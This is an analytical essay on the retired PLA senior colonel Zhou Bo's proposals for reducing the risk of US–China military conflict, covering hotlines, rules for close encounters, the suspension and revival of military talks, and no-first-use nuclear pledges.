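# Zhou Bo on military AI and reducing the risk of US–China conflict

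## Who Zhou Bo is and how the two militaries talk

Zhou Bo is a retired senior colonel of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and a senior fellow at the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He writes and speaks in English, largely for foreign audiences, on how the United States and China could avoid a war that neither of them planned. (A Liaoning politician born in 1962 has the same name.)

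The danger is that an accident could escalate. US ships and aircraft patrol near China to gather intelligence, Chinese ships and aircraft go out to meet them, and in April 2001 a Chinese fighter and a US EP-3 surveillance plane collided over the South China Sea. In the introduction to his 2025 book, available from Pekingnology as *Zhou Bo on Should the World Fear China? (Book Excerpt)*, Zhou assumes that another deadly collision of this kind is only a matter of time, though he hopes he is wrong. He doubts that a collision alone would start a war. He thinks only Taiwan could drag the two countries into a full-blown conflict, and that a war over Taiwan is very unlikely to start by accident because Beijing and Washington choose every word carefully.

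Most of Zhou's remedies are what diplomats call confidence-building measures, steps that lower the chance of one military misreading another. These include giving notice, holding talks, setting up hotlines and agreeing on rules for close encounters. The Cold War model for such rules is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union settled how their ships and aircraft should behave near each other. Zhou also argues for no first use, a pledge never to be the first to use nuclear weapons in a conflict.

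He has said much less about artificial intelligence. The main principle in that debate is human control, which means that people, not AI, decide on the use of force, above all the use of nuclear weapons. It matters most for nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack, advise leaders and transmit nuclear orders.

### From the air force to the op-ed page

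Zhou, who was 62 when The Wire China interviewed him in 2025, comes from Zhuxi county in Hubei province. According to his official biography, CISS's *Zhou Bo*, he began his military service in 1979 and held his first posts in the air force's regional command at Guangzhou. From 1993 he worked on the foreign side of the defence ministry, first as a staff officer, then as deputy head of the Foreign Affairs Office's bureau for West Asia and Africa and later of its general planning bureau. He also served as defence attaché in Namibia and headed the Centre for Security Cooperation in the ministry's Office for International Military Cooperation. During his career he took an MPhil in international relations at Cambridge and spent part of 1999 as a visiting fellow at an Australian army research centre.

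Zhou's posting to the Office for International Military Cooperation matters most here because that office is the Pentagon's counterpart in the annual talks between the two defence ministries. While he worked there he took part in exchanges with the US military, some of which he described in an August 2022 interview with the Chinese news site Guancha, published in English as China Focus' *Zhou Bo*. He once led a team to the Pentagon to negotiate over the legal status of US surveillance by sea and air. Both delegations cited the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but they found it vague enough to support either reading and reached no effective consensus.

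His public career grew out of this work. The CISS biography describes him as a PLA delegate at the Munich Security Conference and at the Shangri-La Dialogue, the yearly gathering of defence ministers and officers in Singapore. Toda Peace Institute's *Zhou Bo* credits him with more than 180 opinion pieces in English. He chose 102 essays written between 2013 and 2024 for *Should the World Fear China?* (Hurst, 2025), which opens with a chapter on managing relations with the United States. The title repeats the first question the German newspaper *Die Zeit* asked him in a 2023 interview. His June 2026 article *Does Pete Hegseth’s volte-face on China reflect an America in decline?* discusses the US defence secretary's milder tone on China at that year's Shangri-La Dialogue.

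None of this is Chinese government policy. Zhou holds no office that could make it so, and he often distinguishes his own views from the government's. In an interview with The Wire China about the South China Sea, he acknowledged that there is a question whether the issue is really one of Chinese sovereignty, then said that China believes it is. In the book, he writes as a commentator, hoping that Beijing will keep to older policies such as caution in using force and avoiding military alliances. He also tells China to get over its "lingering victimhood".

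Zhou is also not a detached observer. CISS says his work includes supervising foreign officers at the PLA's National Defense University, and his conclusions on Taiwan closely follow Beijing's. Pat Cox, a former president of the European Parliament, praised the book as the work of "an articulate insider" and a leading voice of "soft Chinese diplomacy", a description that also gives readers reason for caution.

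Zhou seems to be a good guide to how the PLA sees a problem and how its dealings with the Pentagon work, but a weaker guide to what Beijing will agree to. Because he is retired, he can go further in his proposals than a serving colonel could, but they don't commit anyone and the ministry is free to ignore them.

### CISS and its dialogue with Brookings

CISS, Zhou's present employer, has done more work on AI than he has. Since October 2019, it and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, have run a Track II dialogue on AI and international security. Track II means unofficial talks between scholars, former officials and retired officers of two countries, who can explore ideas without binding their governments. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, count 14 rounds. The two institutions have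 also published project reports and three reports on AI terminology, so that each side knows what the other means by a term.

It is not clear whether Zhou has attended these meetings. The introduction to the CISS volume does not list the participants, and he is not one of its five authors. One of them, the CISS fellow Sun Chenghao, includes retired military officers among the people who can usefully keep such discussions going, so it would be unsurprising if Zhou had taken part. But his fellowship at the host institute does not prove that he did, and neither his writing nor the dialogue's position should be taken to represent the other.

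The volume came out in June 2026, a month after the Chinese and US presidents agreed in Beijing to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. Sun treats the unofficial track as a supplement to official talks, a way for experts to build agreement that governments may later use.

### The official channels

The two militaries have five main channels of their own. They differ a good deal in rank and in purpose.

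| Channel | Start | Who speaks to whom | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maritime consultation agreement | 1998 | Naval and defence officials | Safety when ships and aircraft meet |
| Annual defence ministry talks | 2005 | Pentagon officials and the PLA's Office for International Military Cooperation | Reviewing the year and carrying out what the two sides have agreed |
| Defence hotline | 2008 | The two defence ministries, by direct telephone line | Contact at short notice |
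| Crisis Communications Working Group | October 2020 | Policy officials and PLA officers below ministerial rank | Working out how to communicate in a crisis and how to prevent one |
| Calls between regional commanders | Before August 2022 | The heads of the US and Chinese commands that face each other | Contact close to the front line |

The oldest channel rests on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. Zhou told Guancha that it works at three levels: annual meetings, special meetings and working groups. He traced its origin to heavy US surveillance, which made friction likely. He considers the agreement beneficial but limited in effect. Its meetings are now also used to check on a later document. In 2014 the two countries signed one memorandum on giving notice of major military activities and another on rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air (Stokes and Cooper, 2020,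 *Thinking Strategically About Sino-American Crisis Management Mechanisms*).

The ministry talks, which Stokes and Cooper list as the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, are more of an executive body. The two sides take turns hosting. According to Zhou, the delegates sum up the state of relations, look ahead, make recommendations and carry out what the two militaries have already agreed.

The defence hotline's formal name is the Defense Telephone Link. It is separate from the leaders' hotline that Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed to set up in 1997. Defence attachés in the two embassies provide a slower, everyday route for messages.

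The commander calls took longest to arrive, which Zhou attributes to differences in how the two militaries are structured. American officers want direct contact between the people on the spot, who are likely to run into each other. The Chinese system is more vertical. Any decision that affects relations with the US military "goes all the way to the top", so for the PLA a call between two commanders is a political act as well as a practical one. Zhou shares some of the Chinese unease because, he says, officers at the front tend to lack strategic awareness and can get into trouble without guidance from above.

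The working group has the narrowest brief, which is communication itself. Its members are fairly junior. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, led the American side at the latest session, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). She met Senior Colonel Wang Wei, deputy director of the bureau for the Americas and Oceania in the Office for International Military Cooperation. Zhou once held a similar post for West Asia and Africa. Officials at this level can design a crisis procedure, but by Zhou's description of the Chinese system, they could not decide to use it.

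Other channels have not lasted. In 2017 the chiefs of the two joint staffs agreed to hold a dialogue between their organisations. According to Stokes and Cooper, it took place once, and China cancelled the 2018 session in protest at US sanctions on a PLA department.

### From the cut of August 2022 to late 2026

On 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China's foreign ministry announced eight countermeasures. The first three ended the commander calls, the annual ministry talks and the maritime consultations. Zhou told Guancha that the ministry had "cancelled" these three but "suspended" the other five items. He took the stronger verb as a sign of resolve over Taiwan, but did not think it ruled out resuming the talks. The hotline and the attachés stayed in place.

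Contacts resumed after Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in November 2023. The following April, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, spoke with China's defence minister. Robertson (2024), in *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*, described the call as one of many such conversations at the time. In November 2024, however, the Chinese minister declined to meet Austin, which Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, called the first breakdown in a year.

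By the second half of 2026 the contacts had become frequent again, and more senior. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who heads US Pacific Command, and General Yang Zhibin, who heads the PLA's Eastern Theater Command, held their first bilateral meeting at a conference of Asia-Pacific defence chiefs in Victoria, Canada, which ran from 31 August to 2 September. Yang's command is responsible for the area around Taiwan, so these are two of the officers who would matter most in a crisis there. According to Sputnik's *中美两大战区司令首度会晤，聚焦降低军事误判风险* (2026), they agreed that open high-level channels help to reduce the risk of miscalculation and to keep encounters between their forces safe and professional. The Chinese defence ministry gave the meeting less prominence. Its spokesman mentioned talks with the Americans alongside talks with the French and the Singaporeans, according to *中方在亞太國防軍司令會議倡加強地區防務合作*, from the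 Hong Kong agency 香港中通社.

Three weeks later Xi paid a state visit to the United States. The Chinese summary, China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a promise that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The leaders also agreed on a separate channel for incidents involving AI. The Associated Press noted in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) that the Chinese statement gave few details.

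There is reason for caution about the memorandum. In 2018 James Mattis, then US defence secretary, announced that the two sides had committed to finishing a framework for military crisis communication. Two years later, Stokes and Cooper could not tell whether that commitment had led to anything.

The meetings that followed suggest some momentum. During the visit, Xi said the two militaries should keep up regular dialogue and improve their mechanisms for crisis communication and prevention. When a reporter raised this on 10 October, the Chinese defence ministry's spokesperson, Chen Xi, replied that diplomacy between the leaders sets the course for military relations, according to Xinhua's *国防部：愿同美方一道落实好两国元首重要共识* (2026). This fits Zhou's description of a system in which such decisions come from the top. It also means that continued contact depends on how well the two presidents get along.

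The crisis working group then met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Xinhua's *【双语】国防部：中美两国防务部门就各层级交流对话保持沟通协调* (2026) reports that Chen called it the group's fourth meeting. If that count begins in 2020, the group has met four times in six years, although the Americans describe it as annual. The delegates discussed additional channels and quicker ways to reach each other. When a reporter asked about rumours that the US defence secretary and the Pacific commander would soon visit China, Chen neither confirmed nor denied them.

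The maritime consultations seem to be working best of the five. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026), the two militaries held the year's second working group meeting and the annual session in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. They reviewed how each side had applied the rules of behaviour over the past year and set the agenda for the 2027 working groups.

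The state of the other channels is harder to judge. In their accounts of the November meetings, neither government reported holding a new round of the annual ministry talks, using the hotline or signing the memorandum.

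## Hotlines, military talks and rules for close encounters

Zhou argues that so many channels have achieved so little because the two militaries mean different things by "safety" when they meet to discuss it. The Americans mean the safety of their aircraft, warships and crews, while the Chinese mean the security of China's sovereignty and interests. He drew this distinction at a conference in Vietnam, in remarks published as *China has exercised maximum restraint on South China Sea* (2023), and said the misunderstanding had gone on for decades.

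In the talks, American officers typically raise a recent close call and ask Chinese pilots and captains to keep a safe distance. The Chinese answer that the United States should reduce or end its surveillance. In *US and China should learn from the Cold War*, Zhou (2021) called this a Catch-22 and gave the usual Chinese retort: "You are safest when you stay away." He told Guancha that the Americans talk tactics while the Chinese talk strategy. The Chinese side sees the American request as asking China to guarantee the security of the forces spying on it.

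International law did not settle the matter when Zhou led his team to the Pentagon. Much of the disputed activity takes place in China's exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea up to 200 nautical miles from the coast where a state controls the resources but other countries may sail and fly. Zhou told Guancha that the UN convention requires countries using this freedom to have due regard for the coastal state's interests and to act for peaceful purposes. Washington can argue that upholding the status quo around Taiwan is a peaceful purpose, and Beijing can disagree. In Vietnam, Zhou added that the negotiators, who spent nine years on the text, included such ambiguities deliberately.

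If Zhou is right, even a modest rule about distance is hard for Beijing to accept, because accepting it would mean accepting the surveillance flight itself as legitimate. Better flying could satisfy his American definition, but the Chinese one would require an American withdrawal or something close to it.

### The J-11 and the RC-135

On 21 December 2022 a Chinese navy J-11 fighter intercepted a US Air Force RC-135 surveillance plane over the South China Sea. According to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *USINDOPACOM Statement on Unsafe Intercept of U.S. aircraft over South China Sea* (2022), the fighter flew in front of the RC-135 and within 20 feet of its nose, forcing the US plane to take evasive action. The command released a video.

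The PLA blamed the American plane. According to PLA Daily's *Chinese military rebuts US military's smear on aircraft encounter* (2023), the RC-135 was on a close-in reconnaissance mission near China's southern coast and the Paracel Islands when it ignored repeated warnings, abruptly changed its flight attitude and forced the Chinese plane to the left. A spokesman for the American command, quoted by The Washington Times (2023), stood by the original US account.

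The PLA spokesman accused the American crew of seriously violating the 2014 memorandum on behaviour at sea and in the air, which makes pilots on both sides responsible for professional airmanship and due regard for the other's aircraft. The two militaries disagreed about who had broken these rules, but neither complained that a rule was missing. They also disagreed about whether the RC-135 should have been there at all, which the memorandum does not settle.

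Such near misses are a small share of all encounters. Hu Bo (2022), who studies maritime strategy at Peking University, estimated in *The Real Risks of Military Encounters Between China and the U.S* that there were more than ten encounters a day at sea and in the air around China, most of them safe and professional. He published the estimate that September, a month after Beijing cut the talks, so the rules seem to hold most of the time even when the officers who wrote them aren't meeting.

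### What each proposal would change

Zhou discussed the December encounter in early 2023, in the South China Morning Post's *War in the Taiwan Strait?*. Two Americans, Drew Thompson and Stephen Burgess, responded in the same newspaper's *Would a Cold War-style agreement help prevent China-US tensions from escalating?*. Thompson had managed military relations with China at the Pentagon from 2011 to 2018, and Burgess was a professor at the US Air War College.

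The newspaper presented Zhou as calling for an agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which he has long admired. In *Avoiding Incidents at Sea* (2014), he recalled that American and Soviet ships were deliberately bumping each other in the late 1960s, that the United States proposed talks in March 1968, and that by 1985 the US navy secretary, John Lehman, thought incidents were "way down".

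A Chinese version of the 1972 US–Soviet agreement would add little to what the US and China have already agreed in writing. The U.S. Naval Institute notes that their 1998 maritime consultation agreement adopted many of the 1972 provisions, including confidential annual consultations. The negotiators avoided the phrase "incidents at sea" because of its Cold War associations. They also left out the signals that American and Soviet commanders used to show each other their intentions.

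A code for unplanned encounters, which 21 states adopted at Qingdao in April 2014, partly filled that gap. It includes a basic communications plan and warns against aiming weapons or fire-control radar at the other side. Zhou describes the code as applying to naval ships and naval aircraft, so it would not have covered an air force RC-135. The 2014 memorandum did cover the aircraft, but the encounter still happened. Zhou concedes in the 2023 article that the two countries already have agreements similar to the Soviet one and that these haven't fully worked.

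Thompson thought the historical comparison was poor. The Americans and Soviets began negotiating after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had brought them to the brink of war, whereas the United States and China are not in a cold war and Chinese officials regularly denounce "cold war thinking". The objection has some force, but six years passed between the crisis and the American proposal, and ships ramming each other resemble the J-11 incident more closely than missiles in Cuba do. Burgess thought better of the precedent and said the 1972 agreement contributed to the détente between the two navies. But he said that any agreement between Washington and Beijing would first require better relations and restraint over Taiwan and the South China Sea. He also saw some use in a code of conduct among several countries.

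The historian Zhang, of Wuhan University, is more sceptical about what the original agreement achieved. American records of the negotiation suggest that each government wanted fewer incidents only in ways that suited its other aims, and Zhang concludes that the agreement changed the form of the confrontation without easing the tension. That may be enough for a safety agreement, since pilots who keep their distance are safer whether or not the two governments get along.

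Joint air drills are most relevant to the J-11 case. Zhou points out that the two navies have practised good seamanship together, including drills on unplanned encounters in 2014, 2015 and 2016. He wants the same for pilots, because at modern speeds it is extremely hard to break away once two aircraft are close. A later case supports him. In October 2023, another J-11 closed on an American B-52 bomber at night and came within 10 feet. In *Unprofessional Intercept of US B-52 over South China Sea*, U.S. Indo-Pacific Command worried that the pilot did not know how close he had come to a collision. Training can correct that kind of ignorance, but it would not stop a pilot who flies close on purpose.

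Thompson doubted that the PLA Air Force would agree to such drills, since it might see them as "accepting the presence of US surveillance flights". He added that if Chinese pilots did not fly professionally, no memorandum would prevent an accident. A smaller problem is that Zhou spoke of drills between the two air forces, but the J-11 pilot of December 2022 flew for the navy.

Under reciprocal surveillance, Chinese ships would gather intelligence off the American coast as American ships do off China's. The idea is attractive because it would give Beijing its own reason to defend the freedom to conduct such surveillance. The newspaper listed it among Zhou's suggestions, but in his own article he describes it as an existing idea and doubts it. Chinese ships have occasionally sailed off Guam, Hawaii and the Aleutian Islands, but without bases nearby they could not do so routinely, and he asks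 why they should if China's interests lie in the Western Pacific. Reciprocal surveillance would also not have prevented the fighter's encounter with the RC-135.

Zhou's last proposal was that China amend its law to allow foreign vessels innocent passage. This is the right of a foreign ship to cross another country's territorial sea, the first 12 nautical miles from the coast, as long as the ship does not threaten that country's peace or security. China's law on the territorial sea requires foreign military ships to get government approval first, as Japan's Cabinet Secretariat explains. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *The PRC's Unlawful Restrictions on Innocent Passage of Warships* (2022) calls that requirement unlawful.

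Zhou again cites a Soviet precedent. In 1988 two Soviet frigates pushed an American cruiser and a destroyer out of Soviet waters in the Black Sea. The next year the two governments declared that all ships, including warships, have the right of innocent passage, and Zhou writes that their rivalry at sea then ended. The Cold War was ending at the same time, so the declaration may deserve less credit than he gives it.

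This would be the largest of the four concessions for Beijing, and it would remove one cause of disputes over American warships near Chinese-held islands. It would not have helped in December 2022, because the right applies to ships, while the RC-135 is an aircraft and was, by the American account, in international airspace.

A CISS article suggests instead that the two militaries begin with rules for the uncontested high seas, where sovereignty is not at issue. These rules might well be easier to negotiate, but CISS also acknowledges that most encounters happen close to China.

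Zhou seems to expect limited benefits from any of these measures. In 2021 he wanted as many confidence-building measures as possible: "The longer the list, the smaller the risk of war." Two years later he argued that the superpowers had sat down to talk because they were equally strong, and that the eventual solution for China and the United States is a similar balance. He warned that the years before they reach it may be the most dangerous. On this view, drills and codes are ways of getting through those years, which is a reasonable but more modest case for them. Thompson preferred a still more modest step, which was to resume the regular talks and use them to look for mechanisms that politics would not interrupt.

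### Whether to talk at all

In February 2021, Zhou welcomed the new crisis working group because it discussed crises, whereas earlier meetings had covered only accidents, and because it considered what to do after an incident.

When Beijing cut the talks in August 2022, Zhou told Guancha that the aim was to make Washington more careful, because with less contact the Americans would have to think harder about the risks of any move on Taiwan. He accepted that the two militaries would know less about each other and that uncertainty would grow, but thought the remaining channels would be enough for emergencies.

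By July 2023 he saw that uncertainty as a danger, writing in *Why the US must revoke sanctions on China's defence minister* (Zhou, 2023) that a lack of communication "will inevitably lead to misunderstanding and miscalculation". He blamed Washington, which in 2018 had sanctioned General Li Shangfu, then head of the PLA's equipment department, over purchases of Russian combat aircraft and an air-defence missile system. Li had since become defence minister, and Beijing had declined an American invitation for him to meet Lloyd Austin in Singapore. The Americans said the sanctions did not legally prevent a meeting. Zhou called this argument hypocrisy and warned that five years of silence would be more dangerous than any moment of the Cold War.

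The sanctions can't account for most of Beijing's silence, though they probably did make it humiliating for Li to sit down with the Americans. Beijing cut the channels in August 2022 and refused an American call in February 2023, when Li's predecessor, Wei Fenghe, was still minister. Zhou himself had said the cut was about Taiwan. Beijing dismissed Li in October 2023, which removed the sanctions as a reason to refuse talks, yet in November 2024 a new minister also declined to meet Austin.

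In remarks from Vietnam in early November 2023, Zhou asked what use military talks were if they had been ineffective. He said it was "impossible or extremely difficult" to build what Washington calls guardrails, limits that keep competition from turning into conflict. He feared that tensions would ease only after another deadly collision. A week after Xi and Biden agreed to revive military contacts, Zhou told CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster, that direct talks between regional commands would be the most efficient kind, because aircrews and sailors are the first to face a crisis.

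Some of these views are compatible. Zhou can believe that talks will never settle the quarrel over surveillance and also that they would help after a collision. He came close to this position in his July article, where he wrote that the two militaries often talk at cross-purposes but that this is better than not talking.

His judgments of the silence are harder to reconcile. In 2022 he saw uncertainty as useful pressure on Washington, but by 2023 he was treating it as a hazard and holding Washington responsible. In November 2023 he praised the regional commanders' calls, though he had earlier defended cancelling them along with other channels, even while worrying that front-line officers lacked strategic awareness. His emphasis tends to shift with Beijing's, so his articles on this subject partly reflect the official mood. He explained the decision when Beijing cut the channels and praised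 the commanders' calls once the leaders had approved them.

### Unanswered calls

American critics complain that Beijing doesn't answer hotline calls. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in the Biden White House, said that hotlines tend to "ring endlessly in empty rooms". Morris and Marcrum (2022) quoted him in *Another "Hotline" with China Isn't the Answer* and argued that new lines would only create false hope.

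*Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) lists crises in which American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts or had to wait for a response. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Jiang Zemin refused Clinton's call for several days. After the EP-3 collision in 2001, the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador. During the Pelosi visit, neither Austin nor General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, could reach a counterpart. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon that had entered its airspace, Beijing refused Austin's call and said that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere". Ely Ratner, a senior Pentagon official, told a Senate hearing, "That's really dangerous" (Fortune, 2023).

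The channels have also had successes. In the autumn of 2020 Milley used the defence hotline to assure the Chinese that Donald Trump would not manufacture a crisis before the election. Haenle (2021), in *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren't Talking Much Anymore*, recalled that direct contact with the PLA helped in 2009, when Chinese fishing vessels harassed the American surveillance ship *Impeccable*. Haenle, who was on the White House staff at the time, also observed that incidents the two sides defuse rarely make the news. A list of famous failures therefore makes the channels look worse than they are.

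Critics differ over why Beijing stays silent. Morris and Marcrum think it is stalling until it can negotiate from the strongest position. They cite a 2020 PLA text on strategy that advises officers to plan the channel and timing of any information they release. A Chinese scholar quoted in China Brief's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* agrees that the refusals are deliberate and meant to show resolve. Freeman and McFarland put more weight on Beijing's fear that hotlines, like seatbelts for speeding drivers, will lead the Americans to take more risks near China because they know they can talk their way out of an incident.

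China Brief says a hotline call requires notice, agreement and scheduling before anyone speaks, with a 48-hour window for a response. As of 2024, the defence minister who takes the call did not sit on the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the PLA. Zhou had noticed the effect of these arrangements by 2014, when he called the hotline "responsive rather than proactive".

China Brief reaches the fairly reassuring conclusion that Beijing's silence means it sees no immediate threat of escalation. The 2020 call is consistent with this, since Beijing listened when it thought an American attack was possible. But Beijing could be wrong about the threat, and a commander who has just lost an aircraft would have to infer Beijing's view from an unanswered call.

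In his July 2023 article, Zhou answered the charge that China uses military contact as leverage. Austin had said in Singapore that dialogue "is not a reward. It is a necessity." Zhou replied that Washington had set a precondition of its own by sanctioning Li, and that lifting the sanctions was the real necessity. This is a fair reply about one meeting, but it doesn't answer the general charge. He had come close to admitting it in an August 2022 interview, when he described reducing contact as a way to make Washington more careful over Taiwan.

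Freeman and McFarland take up a proposal by the risk researcher Christian Ruhl for a text hotline, which would suit the Chinese system as Zhou describes it. A junior officer could acknowledge a message without replying to it, giving the leadership time to decide on an answer. This would help with bureaucratic delays but could do little about deliberate silence.

### Zhou's view in 2025 and 2026

Zhou still considers the South China Sea more dangerous than Taiwan. He told The Wire China in June 2025 that public opinion in both countries could make a collision there dangerous even if no fighting followed. He also described a two-day meeting of Chinese and American experts at which each side kept asking the other what it wanted.

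In a January 2026 podcast, Stimson Center's *What China Wants* (2026), Zhou argued that Japan should show restraint if stray Chinese shells fell in its waters during a war over Taiwan. He cited a case from 2015, when bombs from Myanmar's armed forces landed in China and Beijing, he said, resolved the matter quietly because it did not think the act was intentional. (The bombs killed several villagers and Beijing protested publicly, so the case was less quiet than he suggests.) This principle is also a good argument for hotlines, since a government that has caused an accident needs a quick way to say so.

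The Pentagon has been more optimistic than Zhou about the revival of contacts. In July 2026 Alvaro Smith, its senior official for China, told guests at the Chinese embassy in Washington that communication between the militaries was "stronger than it has been in years", according to Robson (2026). When Hegseth made a similar claim in Singapore that spring, Zhou called it "good news if true" in his June article on the speech. He pointed out that talks between the joint staffs and between the two armies had been suspended, asked what new content they would have if they resumed, and suggested rules for military AI.

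Freeman and McFarland are less hopeful. They describe Hegseth's announcement of new military channels in November 2025 as a ritual unlikely to have much practical effect, because Beijing values negotiating such channels more than using them in a crisis. An article in China-US Focus recommends keeping the maritime consultations and the annual ministry talks and restoring the joint staff dialogue. It judges channels by whether they last and produce results. That seems better than seeking a long list of channels, as Zhou did in 2021, because the two countries had plenty in August 2022 and Beijing cut three of them in a day.

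## The case for a no-first-use pledge

In the August *Foreign Policy* essay *The U.S. and China Can Lead the Way on Nuclear Threat Reduction*, Zhou (2024) asked the nuclear powers to promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Such a promise has an advantage over a hotline because it still stands when the US and Chinese militaries aren't speaking.

Zhou thinks a ban on nuclear weapons is out of reach, because no nuclear-armed state has signed the 2017 UN treaty prohibiting them, and that cuts are almost as unlikely. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, and Washington stopped sharing data in response. That November Russia also withdrew its ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests. In these conditions, Zhou writes, Beijing cannot "stand by idly". He concludes that governments can still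 change their policies on when they would use nuclear weapons, and that a no-first-use pledge is the most realistic change because a state that makes one keeps its ability to retaliate.

Zhou's pessimism about treaties has held up. New START expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

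China is the only one of the five nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty with a no-first-use policy. It made the pledge on 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, and said it applied at any time and under any circumstances. Zhou thinks the other four are closer to such a policy than they admit. In 2022 the Biden administration said it would consider nuclear use only "in extreme circumstances" to defend vital interests, and he cannot imagine an interest that would require striking first. Britain uses similar words. His French example is weaker because the "strict sufficiency" he cites concerns the size of an arsenal.

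Mount (2024), a senior fellow at the Federation of American Scientists, partly agrees with Zhou about the Americans. In *No First Use Can Still Help to Reduce US-China Nuclear Risks*, Mount writes that most US defence officials find first use virtually unthinkable. They keep the option for flexibility, out of deference to allies, and in the hope that it makes adversaries cautious. Zhou may therefore be right that Washington is unlikely to use nuclear weapons first, but he may underestimate its reluctance to pledge not to.

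### Through Europe or through Asia

Russia is the hardest case for a no-first-use pledge. The Soviet Union pledged no first use in 1982, and Russia dropped the pledge in 1993. Zhou concedes that Moscow's nuclear hints over Ukraine have partly worked, by keeping NATO out of the fighting and limiting how Kyiv may use American weapons. But he thinks the method depends on bluff, because using even one small nuclear weapon could bring NATO into the war, the outcome Moscow most fears.

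In Europe, Zhou proposes that NATO begin with a unilateral pledge not to use nuclear weapons first against Russia. NATO would then offer to stop expanding if Russia made the same pledge. Zhou says this would be hard to accept, but points out that only Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia and Ukraine are still waiting to join.

The trade looks lopsided because NATO would make a visible concession, at the expense of Georgia and Ukraine, in return for a promise that Moscow has already withdrawn once. Zhou explained in an earlier article, *World needs ‘no first use’ pledge by US, Nato and Russia* (2022), that Moscow made the promise when it was confident of its conventional forces in Europe and abandoned it after they decayed.

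Zhou expects it to be easier to start in Asia. China and Russia have already promised not to use nuclear weapons first against each other, and China and the United States could make the same pledge. He thinks this would calm conflicts involving the Philippines or Japan, reduce the danger from accidental collisions, and make it easier to bring in the Europeans.

Zhou dates the China–Russia no-first-use pledge to 2001, but Niu (2025), in *Nuclear Weapons and China's National Security*, traces it to a joint statement of 1994. Russia had dropped its general pledge a year earlier, so it was willing to give a friendly neighbour an assurance it no longer gave everyone else. This makes the precedent less encouraging for rivals such as the United States and China. A similar US–China pledge would also require more of Washington than of Beijing, because China has already promised all countries that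 it will not use nuclear weapons first.

### The precedents

After India and Pakistan tested nuclear devices in May 1998, China and the United States jointly declared in June that they would not target their nuclear weapons at each other. In May 2000 the five NPT nuclear powers made a similar statement covering all states. In January 2022 the same five agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and China and Russia repeated this when Xi visited Moscow in 2023. Zhou asks what is stopping these governments from pledging no first use if nobody can win such a war.

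Zhou admits that the 1998 declaration was "largely a symbolic and unverifiable step". Crews can retarget a missile in minutes, and no outsider would know. He values the declaration because it eased tension and led to the 2000 statement.

The precedents show that these governments will sign nuclear statements together even when relations are poor. In November 2024, Biden and Xi also agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. However, none of the three statements Zhou cites required any government to change its war plans. Russia signed the 2022 statement a month before it invaded Ukraine, then repeatedly hinted at nuclear use during the war. Zhou also doesn't consider one answer to his question, which is that a government can believe nobody would win a nuclear war and still want its enemies to fear one.

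### From 2022 to the Pugwash talk

Zhou made most of this argument in the earlier article, published in the South China Morning Post in April 2022. That article included the unilateral NATO pledge, the Asian route and the 1998 precedent, but not the offer on NATO expansion. Zhou (2023), in *Ukraine war*, added that idea as a possible "final solution" to nuclear threats in Europe, and in 2024 he made it an explicit exchange.

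He also changed his mind about Russia. In 2022 he told Moscow to "think again" if it believed that nuclear threats had kept American troops out of Ukraine, but by 2024 he accepted that the threats had partly succeeded. This change makes his account of the war more realistic, but it also makes his proposal harder to argue for, because a government whose threats work has less reason to give them up.

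On 8 October 2024 Zhou spoke to the British branch of Pugwash, an international group of scientists concerned with disarmament. The only account here is second-hand. Williams, in *A Chinese Perspective on the Path to Nuclear Disarmament*, reported for a British campaign group that he again proposed the two routes. He also dismissed as "completely ridiculous" the American idea of preparing for a nuclear conflict with China, Russia and North Korea together. (The White House had said that its revised nuclear strategy was not a response to any single country, according to GZERO Media's *Washington tries to reassure Beijing over nuclear strategy*.)

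According to Williams, Zhou said that a no-first-use pledge would be morally binding because it is "clearly verifiable". That would be a considerable change, as he had never claimed this in his articles. In 2022 he defended unverified promises by arguing that "even symbolism is useful". Williams also reports that he described non-targeting as a step beyond no first use, the reverse of what he wrote in August, so her notes may not be exact.

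### Whether anyone would believe it over Taiwan

American scholars have long doubted that China would keep its pledge if it were losing a war over Taiwan. Zhou calls these doubts untenable. He argues that China is better able to honour the pledge now that it is stronger, and that Beijing has never mentioned using nuclear weapons against the people of Taiwan, whom it calls compatriots. He adds that at semi-official talks in Shanghai in March 2024, the Chinese delegation said it was absolutely convinced that China would win a conventional fight.

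The doubters are asking what China would do in a war it was losing, and all of this describes a war it is winning. They are also asking about American ships and bases, not only the people of Taiwan.

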